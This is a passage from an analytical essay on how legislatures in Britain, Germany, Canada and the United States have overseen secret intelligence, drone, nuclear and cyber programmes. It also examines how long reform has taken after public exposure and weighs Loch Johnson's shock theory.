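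From what it saw, the committee had no doubt that Khan was a very serious threat. He had recruited people to carry out attacks and given them bomb-making instructions, and there was no realistic way to arrest him in Syria. But it could not judge how ministers had decided that the threat amounted to an imminent armed attack, the government's legal ground for killing him in self-defence.

The committee also noticed that the July 2015 assessment omitted a point from the March version. In March, government analysts had written that killing only one of Khan and his associate Junaid Hussain would not significantly disrupt their plots. (An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan died.) The committee saw no explanation for the omission, which it could detect only because it had both originals.

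Officials assured the committee that the March assessment contained everything in the withheld submission. The committee answered that "oversight and scrutiny depend on primary evidence" and that it could not assure Parliament that it had the full facts. Cameron had said he wanted to avoid diverting staff from urgent operations, which was a fair reason to limit interviews but not to withhold a paper that already existed.

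The committee finished its report in December 2016. The last requests for cuts arrived on 12 April 2017, six days before Theresa May called an election. To publish before Parliament dissolved, the committee accepted every cut without challenge.

Parliament's other main inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016), examined the legal case for such strikes, but its members could not see the intelligence. The intelligence committee saw the intelligence but drew no conclusion on the law, so no committee could test whether the facts met the legal standard. The campaign group Rights and Security International argued in *Limited accountability* that the affair showed how little the intelligence committee could oversee targeted killing. Despite their weaknesses, American committee aides had at least watched video of strikes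 about once a month.

### Staff, money and access

The Intelligence and Security Committee's staff work for the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Since 2013 the committee has also overseen two units of that department. Both sides agreed at the time that the committee's staff should move out of the department, but they never did. According to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), the Cabinet Office cut the committee's allocation from 15.1 full-time posts to 9, and its budget from £1.84 million to £1.425 million. Over the same period the two Cabinet Office units more than doubled their staff. Annual spending by the organisations the committee oversees rose by £3 billion, and at times the committee could not do the job the law gave it.

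Its remit is also out of date. A 2013 agreement with the prime minister lists the bodies the committee oversees, but from 2018 the government spread national security work to other departments, including those for trade and education, without adding their new teams to the list. Ordinary parliamentary committees oversee those teams but don't have routine access to secrets.

In May 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) publicly declared an "oversight crisis." A minister said in an April 2026 answer that the Cabinet Office had since agreed to the extra money and staff the committee had requested (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). Officials were still discussing how the committee's office should operate.

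Another dispute concerned a leak in February 2022, when the Defence Ministry lost data about Afghans who had applied to come to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces. From September 2023 a court order forbade anyone even to mention that the order existed, and Parliament did not learn of the leak until July 2025. The Intelligence and Security Committee then used its statutory powers to demand the intelligence assessments, according to its *Press Notice* (2025). Ben Wallace, defence secretary at the time of the leak, said on the radio that Defence Intelligence dealt with the committee voluntarily. The committee replied that "there is nothing voluntary about it." In August 2026 the Commons Defence Committee blamed the wider failure on "prolonged secrecy" and "weak accountability," among other things, according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable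 systemic failure', MPs find* (2026).

### Germany's interception commission

West Germany's first interception law came from a bargain between parties. When the country regained most of its sovereignty in 1955, the United States, Britain and France kept the right to open mail and tap phones there to protect their troops. They would give up this right once German authorities had adequate powers of their own. Granting those powers required a two-thirds majority to amend Article 10 of the constitution, which protects private communications. The governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had the votes, and in 1968 it passed the amendment and a law known as the G10 Act.

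The Act replaced the courts with a commission. Its chair had to be qualified as a judge, and a parliamentary body appointed its members. The commission decided whether each interception was lawful and necessary, and the minister had to end any that it rejected. In practice ministers usually asked the commission before starting. This gave Germany an outside body that could stop wiretaps, ten years before Congress created the American surveillance court. However, secret agreements from 1968 let the Allies go on requesting surveillance until Germany cancelled the agreements in August 2013, after the Snowden disclosures.

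A group of German lawyers challenged the Act in Strasbourg, though they could not show that anyone had intercepted their communications. In 1978 the court upheld the Act, but it also held that people could complain about a secret surveillance law without proving that they were targets. The US Supreme Court requires such proof, and in 2013 it rejected a challenge to Section 702 for lack of it. This difference largely explains why European courts have shaped surveillance law more than American courts have.

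In Germany, a separate parliamentary control panel has overseen the intelligence services as a whole since 1978. The government must tell the panel about the services' general activities and any events of special importance, and the panel can demand files and question staff. The Bundestag elects the panel's members, so the majority can keep parties out. In 2025, candidates from the far-right Alternative for Germany and from the Left party failed to win enough votes.

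After the Snowden disclosures, the Bundestag opened an inquiry in March 2014. A quarter of its members can normally force an inquiry and demand evidence, but the opposition held less than a quarter of the seats, so the Bundestag changed its rules to give it similar rights. The inquiry examined how the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had used search terms from the NSA, some of them aimed at European governments and companies. The government refused to hand over the list of terms and had a retired judge read it instead. The Constitutional Court upheld the refusal in 2016.

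That year the coalition passed a law that largely authorised the BND's existing collection abroad, much as Congress had done for the NSA in 2008. Reporters Without Borders and a group of journalists, most of them foreign, challenged the German law. In May 2020 the Constitutional Court ruled that Article 10 protected foreigners abroad as well, and gave legislators until the end of 2021 to replace the law.

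The court also specified that oversight should come from a permanent, independent body with its own staff and budget and the power to make binding decisions, as a court would. The BND was not to withhold information from this body by citing promises to foreign partners. The Bundestag passed a new law ten months later, and the Independent Control Council started work in January 2022. Its judges must approve the main types of foreign surveillance before it begins.

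The journalists needed Snowden's disclosures to know what to challenge, but the court's ruling produced a strong overseer. The coalition's own response to the scandal in 2016 had mostly protected the BND.

### A decade of argument over armed drones

German forces began flying unarmed Israeli drones in Afghanistan in 2010. By 2012 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, was arguing publicly for armed ones. Many Germans associated armed drones with the American killings in Pakistan and Yemen, and the Social Democrats were divided. When they joined the Christian Democrats in government in 2013, the two parties agreed to examine the legal and ethical questions before buying any armed drones.

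The Bundestag could hold up the purchase because, by long-standing practice, the defence ministry had to bring any contract above €25 million to the budget committee. In June 2017 the Social Democrats blocked a contract for the Heron TP, a larger Israeli drone that could carry weapons. A year later they agreed to lease five unarmed Heron TPs and to postpone the decision on arming them. The ministry held public debates in 2020, and the Bundestag's defence committee heard outside experts. That December the Social Democrats' leaders said the country had still not discussed the question enough, and their own defence spokesman resigned his post in protest.

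The deadlock ended in November 2021, when the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats negotiated a new coalition. Their agreement allowed armed drones to protect soldiers abroad, under binding and transparent conditions, and rejected extrajudicial killings. On 6 April 2022 the budget committee released about €150 million to arm the drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine six weeks earlier made the vote easier, but the parties had already agreed to allow armed drones.

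This is the clearest case here of a legislature consenting to a weapon in advance. The Bundestag also controls where the armed forces may use it. In 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that they generally need the Bundestag's approval before an armed deployment abroad, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure.

The delay meant that German soldiers in Afghanistan never got the armed drones that supporters had argued from the start would protect them. The last of those soldiers left in June 2021, before the vote. The Heron TP was an ordinary military contract with nothing secret about it, so legislators, churches and campaigners could argue about it openly, and they had learned from ten years of American strikes what to worry about. The Bundestag had no comparable say over the BND's search terms, which even its own inquiry could not read.

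### Canada's committee of parliamentarians

The immediate cause of Canada's decision to create its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians in 2017 was an election promise rather than one dominant scandal, though earlier scandals had played a part. Police misconduct in the 1970s led to an expert review body in 1984. In 2006, an inquiry into the case of Maher Arar, whom the United States had sent to Syria, where he was tortured, added to the pressure. In 2015, Justin Trudeau's Liberals voted for a Conservative anti-terrorism law that many of their supporters disliked, and promised to add oversight if they won the election. They won, and copied much of the British model.

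| | Britain | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Each house, from the prime minister's nominees | The Bundestag, by a majority of all its members | The government, on the prime minister's recommendation |
| Who chooses the chair | The committee | The panel | The government |
| Who can withhold information | Ministers | The government, on limited grounds | Ministers |
| Who can cut reports | The prime minister, after consulting the committee | The panel, within secrecy rules | The prime minister |

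### What a government with a majority can copy

A parliament like Britain's could copy most of Congress's written rules, such as signed findings, 48-hour notices and expiry dates, but it could not easily copy the rivalry with the executive that helps Congress enforce them. Congress ended the covert action in Angola by cutting off its funds over President Ford's objections, and Ford stayed in office. In Westminster, the governing party's MPs would have to defeat their own leaders to cut off funds this way. Senators got the drone memos by holding up John Brennan's nomination as CIA director, but British MPs have no vote on who runs MI6.

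Governing-party MPs occasionally rebel. In February 2026 they were angry about Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington who had leaked government information and had links to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The government had to accept a motion that let the intelligence committee decide what could be cut on security grounds from government papers about him. By 5 March the committee had ruled on its first document and directed officials to make the cut, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026). In November the Cabinet Office's top official, Little (2026), wrote that the committee might receive more papers. The committee never had such power over the Khan papers because too few government MPs cared enough to insist on it.

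A coalition partner can apply pressure more regularly, since it can block a decision without bringing down the government. The Social Democrats delayed armed drones this way, and Britain's Liberal Democrats used the same power to stop a surveillance bill in 2013. But Britain's voting system usually gives one party a majority, so there is often no coalition partner to do this.

Courts are easier to copy because they don't depend on who won the last election, but they are slow. Campaigners took GCHQ's bulk interception to Strasbourg in 2013. The court ruled in 2021 that the system had lacked proper safeguards, but by then Parliament had already replaced the law. Courts also depend on agencies telling them the truth. In July 2026 the British government promised tighter control of MI5 after a tribunal found that the service had repeatedly given "a false account" of its dealings over an informer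 (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer*). MI5 had sworn in court that it never confirmed or denied his role, but one of its officers had told a BBC journalist about it.

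## Has oversight ever come before a scandal?

The Bundestag voted on armed drones before Germany had any, but the purchase was not secret. It is harder to find a legislature that made rules for a secret weapon when no abuse had prompted them. Congress has come close at least three times: with nuclear weapons in 1946, the Pentagon's special access programmes in 1987, and military cyber operations from 2013.

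### Paying for the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, at first ran on money that Congress had given the army for other things. By 1944 it needed more. Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the scientist Vannevar Bush described the project to Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. Stimson and Bush then briefed a few senators. An official telephoned one senator an hour beforehand and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson.

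*The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) names seven legislators who knew about the Manhattan Project, though other accounts give four or eight. The army told Rayburn where in the budget it would hide its request, and the House leaders told a few appropriators not to question it. Congress approved $800 million that year under the heading "expediting production." Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates and found no questions about it. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) recounts the historian Barton Bernstein's criticism that Edmondson's original article contained errors and presented old knowledge as a discovery. But Pry gives much the same account of the money, using the recollections of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

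By February 1945 the project had cost $1.2 billion and employed about 120,000 people, and legislators were hearing about it from constituents. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, warned him of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the project's site in Washington state. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee that funded the army, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson met Engel and two colleagues and told them that he did not know the nature of the project. He advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being." Engel visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Truman had become president.

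Pry argues that historians have underrated Congress, because the bomb would have been impossible without its leaders' help. He is right that the project needed the money they secured, but they had no means of judging the project itself. Senator Elmer Thomas had never heard of fission before his briefing, and Bush later wrote that Congress had paid because its leaders trusted Stimson. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes this arrangement as the template for later secret programmes, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

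### A committee within a year

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Truman announced it the same day. One month later, two senators introduced the first proposals for controlling atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, wanted a board of executive officials. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, wanted a joint committee of Congress to study the subject.

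The War Department's own bill would have kept atomic energy largely under military influence, with a powerful commission in charge. At a House hearing, Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether the bill left Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations," and Groves said yes. Several senators objected even to letting the Military Affairs Committee handle the bill, because that would suggest that atomic energy was only for war. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. Truman had endorsed it but privately withdrew his support because it would have made the commissioners very hard for a president to remove.

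The Senate gave the subject to a special committee chaired by McMahon. His bill created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the laboratories and weapons plants, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. Hiroshima was both the first use of the bomb and its public exposure, so the deployment lag and the disclosure lag were both five days short of a year. For covert action, the deployment lag was about twenty-six years. This comparison makes Congress look somewhat better than it should, since almost all its members knew nothing about the bomb during the war and had no say in whether to use it.

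Congress paid attention because the bomb had been demonstrated publicly. The fight over military control led it to want an overseer of its own, since members were about to give five commissioners what Representative Clare Boothe Luce called "vast dictatorial domestic powers." Yet neither chamber gave the Joint Committee itself much thought, and the floor debates were mostly about patents and private business. Two scholars of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, suggested in 1961 that its designers may have been copying the small group of legislators who had watched over the project during the war.

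### What made the Joint Committee powerful

The Joint Committee had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of the nine could come from one party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to give the committee any information on atomic energy it requested. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions while it could still change them.

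The committee also had almost sole jurisdiction over atomic energy, since both chambers had to send it every bill that dealt mainly with the subject. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one could write a bill and report it to the House and Senate together. If the two chambers passed different versions, the committee's own members negotiated the final text in conference. Only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed a conference between 1958 and 1977.

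The committee averaged about twenty staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether Congress could revive the model for intelligence. A 1946 law limited most other committees to four professionals and six clerks. The Joint Committee could also borrow the AEC's own experts. From 1951 the AEC had to put some decisions before the committee, such as sharing secret data with another country, and then wait thirty days while Congress was in session. This gave legislators time to block them. (In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not veto executive decisions without passing a law, but an agency can still have to wait while Congress considers one.)

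The Joint Committee knew far more about nuclear weapons than others in Congress, as Stuart Symington's experience shows. Symington served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The intelligence committees later received the same right to be "fully and currently informed," first in a 1978 order by President Carter and then in the 1980 Act. That right did not stop Reagan from hiding the Iranian arms sales for ten months. It had made little difference to the Joint Committee at first either. Green and Rosenthal found that the committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began pressing the AEC to expand. In the mid-1950s it fought the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who withheld some information on the ground that he was also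 the president's confidential adviser. Strauss declined another term in 1958, and the committee's senators approved John McCone as his successor only after McCone gave assurances that he shared their view of how to run the AEC.

The AEC also had a reason to be open with the committee, because it often wanted the committee's protection, especially from the House appropriators. Intelligence agencies have sometimes needed allies in Congress too, but rarely to defend the operations they were hiding from it.

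### An overseer that wanted more

No other body in the American record comes close to the Joint Committee in how much it was told, how well it could check and how much it could stop. But it mostly used its powers to make the executive do more. Observers credit it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, from admirals who opposed it. It ignored budget ceilings and authorised projects that presidents opposed. Green and Rosenthal thought that if ordinary committees had been in charge, the country would almost certainly have spent substantially less on atomic energy.

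Symington was shocked by how closely the committee worked with the agencies it was supposed to watch, and by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, head of the navy's reactor programme, had over it. Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that he could not always tell which decisions were the committee's and which were the AEC's. Legislators who have helped make a decision are in a poor position to criticise it later, and nobody else in Congress had the information to do so.

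The arrangement lost support as commercial reactors opened and people living near them asked about safety. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the committee had championed its promotion. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." The charge was harsh but had some basis, though the committee had more often pushed the AEC and the industry forward than followed them.

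Congress had already split up the AEC in 1974, giving safety regulation to a separate agency. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's legislative powers, and that September Congress abolished the committee by law. The duty to keep Congress informed passed to the committees that divided its work, according to the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. Splitting the work ended the monopoly but did not produce the sceptics that critics had wanted. John Garamendi, a California Democrat in the House, argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* (2026) that Congress still defers too readily to the nuclear weapons establishment and does too little to weigh costs and risks.

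### Secret weapons budgets

Special access programmes had existed for decades when the Reagan administration's arms build-up made them expensive. The Pentagon was developing stealth aircraft and other weapons whose costs did not appear openly in the budget. In February 1987 the reporter Tim Weiner described this "black budget" in a series for the *Philadelphia Inquirer*. That December, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report on special access programmes.

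Some exposure came first, but Weiner had mainly revealed how much the Pentagon was spending in secret. The members of Congress who approve spending had an interest in knowing where the money went, so they had reason to object even without evidence of a crime.

The law, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires the defence secretary to report every year to the armed services and appropriations committees. For each programme, the report gives a short description, the main milestones, its cost so far and its estimated cost over the next four years. A separate report must justify each new programme and identify similar existing ones, so that legislators can spot duplication. The first annual report also had to cover spending over the previous five years.

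In 1990 Congress added a stronger rule that bars the Pentagon from starting a special access programme until thirty days after notifying the committees. Neither the covert action laws nor the rules for drone strikes require such a wait. The committees still cannot veto a programme, but they have a month to object or start cutting off its money before the Pentagon has spent much.

The law has a large exception. If the secretary decides that putting certain information in a report would harm national security, only the chair and senior minority member of each committee and defence subcommittee receive it, at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress. Programmes handled this way are called "waived". Their overseers are in roughly the position of Rayburn and his colleagues in 1944, except that the law now entitles them to cost figures. According to a note in the Code, the duty to send the two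 annual reports ended after 2021, under a law that cut back the Pentagon's reporting to Congress. The thirty-day wait has no end date.

A duty to report to Congress can achieve little when the Pentagon's leaders are themselves misinformed, as they were about the A-12, the navy's stealth attack aircraft. In April 1990 Defence Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the programme was sound, because the people who knew about its problems had not told him. Within weeks the contractors admitted that the aircraft was badly late and would exceed its agreed price. Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars. Independent auditors inside the programme might have found the problems.

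### Cyber operations

The best-known American cyber attack was at first kept secret even from most of the US government. From about 2008, malicious software later named Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. In June 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel were behind it, though the US government has never officially acknowledged its role. Senators from both parties responded to the report mainly by demanding to know who had leaked the story.

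Seven months later, the 2013 defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to brief the armed services committees every quarter on its offensive cyber operations and its significant defensive ones. This filled a gap in the committees' existing system of reports, to which Congress had added quarterly briefings on counterterrorism operations at the end of 2011. The Senate Armed Services Committee had raised the subject of cyber operations before the *Times* story, although the timing of the act fits a response to Stuxnet. Early in 2011, in written questions to a nominee for the Pentagon's top intelligence post, the committee noted that the department's quarterly reports on clandestine activities had left out cyber operations.

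The 2018 act, which became law in December 2017, borrowed even more directly from the rule for drone strikes. It required written notice of a "sensitive military cyber operation" to the same committees within the same 48 hours. Mac Thornberry, who had pushed for the drone rule, sponsored the cyber version with senior members of both parties.

Exposure helped by making cyber attacks possible to discuss. The files Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 included a secret presidential directive on them, so by 2017 nobody could credibly deny that the United States carried them out. But legislators took the wording of the cyber rule from the drone rule, which they had written after years of controversy over killings in Pakistan and Yemen. Because they could reuse that rule, they did not need a scandal over cyber attacks to start overseeing them.

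Copying the old rule was quick, but the new rule had the same weaknesses. The committees learn of an operation after it happens. The rule exempts covert action and operations in places where American forces are already fighting. Congress later required notice only for operations that the Pentagon rates as carrying at least a medium risk of consequences such as detection or political retaliation. In August 2018 another law classed clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, so they need no presidential finding.

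That same summer, President Trump signed a secret directive that gave commanders more freedom to launch cyber operations. Leaders from both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked to see it, and the White House refused. Congress had to demand access in the defence act of December 2019, and members read the document early in 2020. For about a year and a half, the committees had a right to hear about individual operations within two days but could not see the rules under which commanders approved them.

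### When Congress acts early

None of these cases shows Congress regulating a weapon that the public had never heard of. Hiroshima, the *Inquirer* series and Stuxnet had each made the subject public before Congress acted. Congress could act without proof of wrongdoing, but only once the public knew about the subject.

Oversight before a scandal also needed members with something to gain. McMahon, a newcomer, got to chair a committee. The armed services committees had a stake in the cyber rules because, if the Pentagon did not report secret operations to them, the intelligence committees might oversee those operations instead, or nobody might. The members' reward did not depend on voters, since knowing a secret and having authority over it brought them power inside Congress. The prospect of that power can lead members to establish oversight before a scandal, but it gives them little reason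 to share what they learn or to be hard on a programme that makes their committee important.

The Joint Committee was early and strong, in conditions that are unlikely to recur. A new weapon had just destroyed two cities, the wartime system for running it was ending, and the president and Congress each distrusted the military's plan for replacing that system. There was not yet an agency with established practices to defend. Congress imposed the later rules on large organisations that were already operating, and those rules were easier to pass partly because they required so little, such as the paperwork the Pentagon must do to give notice after the fact.

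The thirty-day rule of 1990 is the most useful exception, because it applies to a kind of secrecy and not to a particular technology. The Pentagon has to notify Congress of a new special access programme whether or not anyone outside has heard of the weapon. But the rule covers only programmes that the Pentagon designates as special access. The Pentagon also restricted some programmes to named people under "alternative compensatory control measures," which the 1987 law did not cover. Congress had to write a second law for those, and it copied most of the reporting duties but not the thirty-day wait.

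## What sets off reform, and how long does it take?

Congress has taken from three months to eleven years to pass a law or set up a committee in response to the exposure of a secret activity. The median for the nine American cases in the table is 17 months. The table gives both lags in months, ignoring days.

| Case | First use | Public exposure | First binding rule | Standing body | Deployment lag | Disclosure lag |
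|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Aug 1945 | Aug 1945 | Aug 1946 | Aug 1946 | 12 | 12 |
| Covert action | Apr 1948 | Sep 1974 | Dec 1974 | May 1976 | 320 | 3 |
| Signals intelligence | Aug 1945 | Dec 1974 | Oct 1978 | May 1976 | 369 | 17 |
| Iran arms sales | Jan 1986 | Nov 1986 | Aug 1991 | Already existed | Rules existed | 57 |
| Special access programmes | Unknown | Feb 1987 | Dec 1987 | Already existed | Unknown | 10 |
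| Warrantless surveillance | Oct 2001 | Dec 2005 | Jul 2008 | Already existed | Rules existed | 31 |
| Bulk phone records | Oct 2001 | Jun 2013 | Jun 2015 | Already existed | Rules existed | 24 |
| Armed drones | Oct 2001 | Nov 2002 | Dec 2013 | Already existed | 146 | 133 |
| Cyber operations | About 2008 | Jun 2012 | Jan 2013 | Already existed | About 60 | 7 |

The sums for the longer disclosure lags are:

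- Seymour Hersh's article on CIA spying at home (December 1974) to the Senate intelligence committee (May 1976): 12 + 5 = 17 months.
- The same article to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (October 1978): 36 + 10 = 46 months.
- The Iran arms sales (November 1986) to the covert action law (August 1991): 48 + 9 = 57 months.
- The *New York Times* report on warrantless surveillance (December 2005) to the law that created Section 702 (July 2008): 24 + 7 = 31 months.
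- Edward Snowden's disclosures (June 2013) to the USA Freedom Act (June 2015): 24 months.
- The drone strike in Yemen (November 2002) to the notice rule (December 2013): 132 + 1 = 133 months.

Some of these figures depend on which response is counted and which date the wait is measured from. Congress gave the CIA an independent inspector general about three years after the Iran affair became public, well before the 1991 law, and it passed a temporary surveillance law 20 months after the 2005 report. Using those earlier laws would leave the median at 17 months. Measuring the signals intelligence case from October 1975, when the NSA's director first publicly described its watch list, would shorten the wait for the Senate committee to 7 months and lower the median to 12.

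### Before exposure and after it

Most of the deployment lag for signals intelligence came before the public knew anything. Hersh's article came 352 months after the first telegrams, and the Senate committee followed 17 months later. For drones, most of the lag came after exposure, and exposure was not enough to make Congress act. The publicised strike in Yemen came only 13 months after the first strike in Afghanistan, but Congress then took 133 months to require notice of the military's strikes.

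Covert action seems to resemble signals intelligence only if we count from the disclosures about Chile, which gives 317 months of secrecy and a 3-month response. But newspapers had reported in the spring of 1961 that the CIA organised the Bay of Pigs landing. Counting from that April, Congress took 164 months to pass its first covert action law, about half of the whole deployment lag.

The date of first use is just as debatable. If the count for signals intelligence starts with the creation of the NSA in October 1952, the deployment lag falls from 369 months to 283. If the count for nuclear weapons starts with the Manhattan Project in 1942, the lag grows from one year to about four. For drones, the end date also depends on whether inspection matters more than notice. If it does, the lag is 99 months, from the first strike to January 2010, when congressional aides began their monthly reviews.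 The cyber lag is counted from Stuxnet, and any earlier operation would lengthen it.

On most of these choices, Congress regulated drones and cyber operations much sooner than it had the CIA and the NSA. It may have learned from experience, but it also had intelligence committees, reporting rules to copy and a defence bill that passed every year, so each new rule took less work.

### Johnson's shock theory

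Loch Johnson's *A Shock Theory of Congressional Accountability for Intelligence* (2006) offers the best-known explanation of why Congress acted on covert action in 1974 and not in 1961. Johnson argues that a major scandal or intelligence failure shocks legislators out of their usual neglect and into investigating intensely. For months or even years afterwards, they inspect the agencies closely and pass reforms, until their attention fades and the conditions for another shock build up.

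Johnson counts an event as a shock if leading newspapers cover it for several weeks running, with at least a few stories on the front page. The *New York Times* ran 200 stories on the CIA between June and December 1974, including nine on the front page in December. In December 1986 it ran eighteen front-page stories about possible intelligence abuses connected with Nicaragua.

Rumour had a much weaker effect. Talk that the White House was still helping the contras had circulated in Washington since 1984. Leaders of the intelligence committees eventually questioned the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, and Oliver North at the White House. Both men denied it, and the legislators dropped the subject.

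Between 1974 and 2006 Johnson found five major shocks:

- the domestic spying scandal of 1974
- the Iran-Contra affair
- the 1994 discovery that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was spying for Moscow
- the attacks of September 2001
- the mistaken reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

He also listed twelve major responses by Congress, and eleven of them followed one of these shocks. The exception was a 1982 law against revealing the names of secret agents, which the CIA had wanted.

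Eleven out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the list includes several critical reports, a reorganisation of the intelligence agencies, and the Patriot Act, which gave the agencies more power. Only six of the twelve gave overseers new rights or put new limits on the agencies. Four of those followed the 1974 scandal, two followed Iran-Contra, and none followed the three intelligence failures.

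Manosevitz (2018), a CIA analyst who reviewed Johnson's later book *Spy Watching*, complained that it drifts from accountability into the separate question of why intelligence fails. The criticism applies here too, because Congress has a reason to restrain an agency that breaks the law but is more likely to give money and powers to one that misses an attack.

Failures can still lead to better oversight. In October 2004, 37 months after the September 2001 attacks, the Senate abolished the eight-year term limit for members of its intelligence committee and created a subcommittee for oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 9/11 Commission, the independent inquiry into the attacks, had recommended both changes. But Congress did not adopt the commission's main proposals, which were to merge the House and Senate intelligence committees or let them control appropriations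 as well.

Johnson's reasoning may also be circular. He describes the 1974 scandal as the first alarm loud enough to bring a major response from Congress, which comes close to measuring the shock by its effect. He counts the Ames case as a major shock, though he doubts that it caught the wider public's attention. In 2003 he counted four shocks and about three years of intense investigation since 1975, but in 2006 he counted five shocks and about six years.

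His coding of the first covert action law is doubtful too. His table attributes the Hughes-Ryan Amendment to the domestic spying scandal, but both chambers had passed it before Hersh's article appeared. The amendment did still follow an exposure, and a footnote in the same chapter attributes it to the reports about Chile.

Johnson helped to make the reforms he is judging, so he has unusual knowledge of these events and a stake in them. He was special assistant to the chair of the 1975–76 Senate inquiry and then ran the staff of a House subcommittee on intelligence oversight, according to a biographical note in *Congressional Supervision of America's Secret Agencies* (Johnson, 2004).

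The Snowden disclosures are harder for the theory to explain. Slick (2018), in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes*, notes that Johnson himself accepts that they led to months of front-page stories but only a modest law. Newspaper coverage, then, does not predict how strong a reform will be. Slick, who served in the CIA and in George W. Bush's White House, otherwise thinks the pattern of shock and neglect is easy to recognise, and it probably is, at least for the 1970s and 1980s.

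### Other explanations

Several other conditions might explain why Congress acted when it did. The table lists the clearest cases for and against each.

| Explanation | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page shock | Senate committee (1976), surveillance law (1978), covert action law (1991) | Special access programmes (1987), cyber operations (2013) |
| Divided government | Hughes-Ryan (1974), Senate committee (1976), USA Freedom Act (2015) | Atomic energy (1946), House committee (1977), surveillance law (1978) |
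| Weakened president | Hughes-Ryan (1974), Senate committee (1976) | Covert action law (1991), Section 702 (2008) |
| End of a war | Atomic energy (1946), Hughes-Ryan (1974), Senate committee (1976) | Special access programmes (1987), Section 702 (2008) |
| Victims at home | Senate committee (1976), surveillance law (1978), USA Freedom Act (2015) | Hughes-Ryan (1974), covert action law (1991), drones (2013) |
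| Plan already drafted | Senate committee (1976), cyber operations (2013) | 48-hour notice of findings (proposed in 1976, dropped in 1991) |

The Senate committee of 1976 is the most important reform in the record, but it fits every explanation of what sets off reform. Choosing between the explanations therefore depends almost entirely on the weaker cases.

Divided government means that the president's opponents control at least one chamber of Congress. In eight of the nine cases, the first law or committee came under divided government. But government was divided in about three-quarters of the years from 1969 to 2016, so chance alone would have put about six of the eight cases since 1969 in such years.

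Divided government seems to affect whether an inquiry starts more than what it produces. When the *Times* exposed warrantless surveillance in 2005, Republicans held the White House and both chambers and resisted calls for a major investigation. Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007, but the laws that followed gave President Bush most of what he wanted.

The 2008 law also counts against the idea that Congress restrains weak presidents, since Bush was deeply unpopular by then. So does the 1991 law, which his father signed while popular, although he kept his freedom over when to notify Congress. The best case for the idea is Gerald Ford, who became president when Richard Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal and had never been elected president or vice president. Langston describes a Democratic Congress eager to challenge Ford's authority. Ford appointed his own commission on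 the CIA under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, but both chambers investigated anyway. Townley concludes that Ford achieved none of his strategic aims in the affair.

The end of a war gives legislators a reason to reconsider powers they had accepted in an emergency. This explanation fits 1946 well, when the wartime arrangements for the bomb were about to end. It is harder to test for the 1970s because the Vietnam War and Nixon's presidency ended within a year of each other, and both made Americans distrust the executive.

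The location of the victims is a better guide to whom a law will protect than to whether Congress will act. The surveillance laws of 1978 and 2015 both did far more for people inside the United States than for foreigners abroad. Johnson argues that the Bay of Pigs and the CIA's failure to predict the Korean War caused relatively little stir in Congress because the victims were abroad. But Chile was abroad too, and the disclosures about it led to the first covert action law.

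Congress itself was arguably the injured party in the Iran affair. Johnson thinks members might have reacted sharply even without public interest, because the White House had defied their control over spending.

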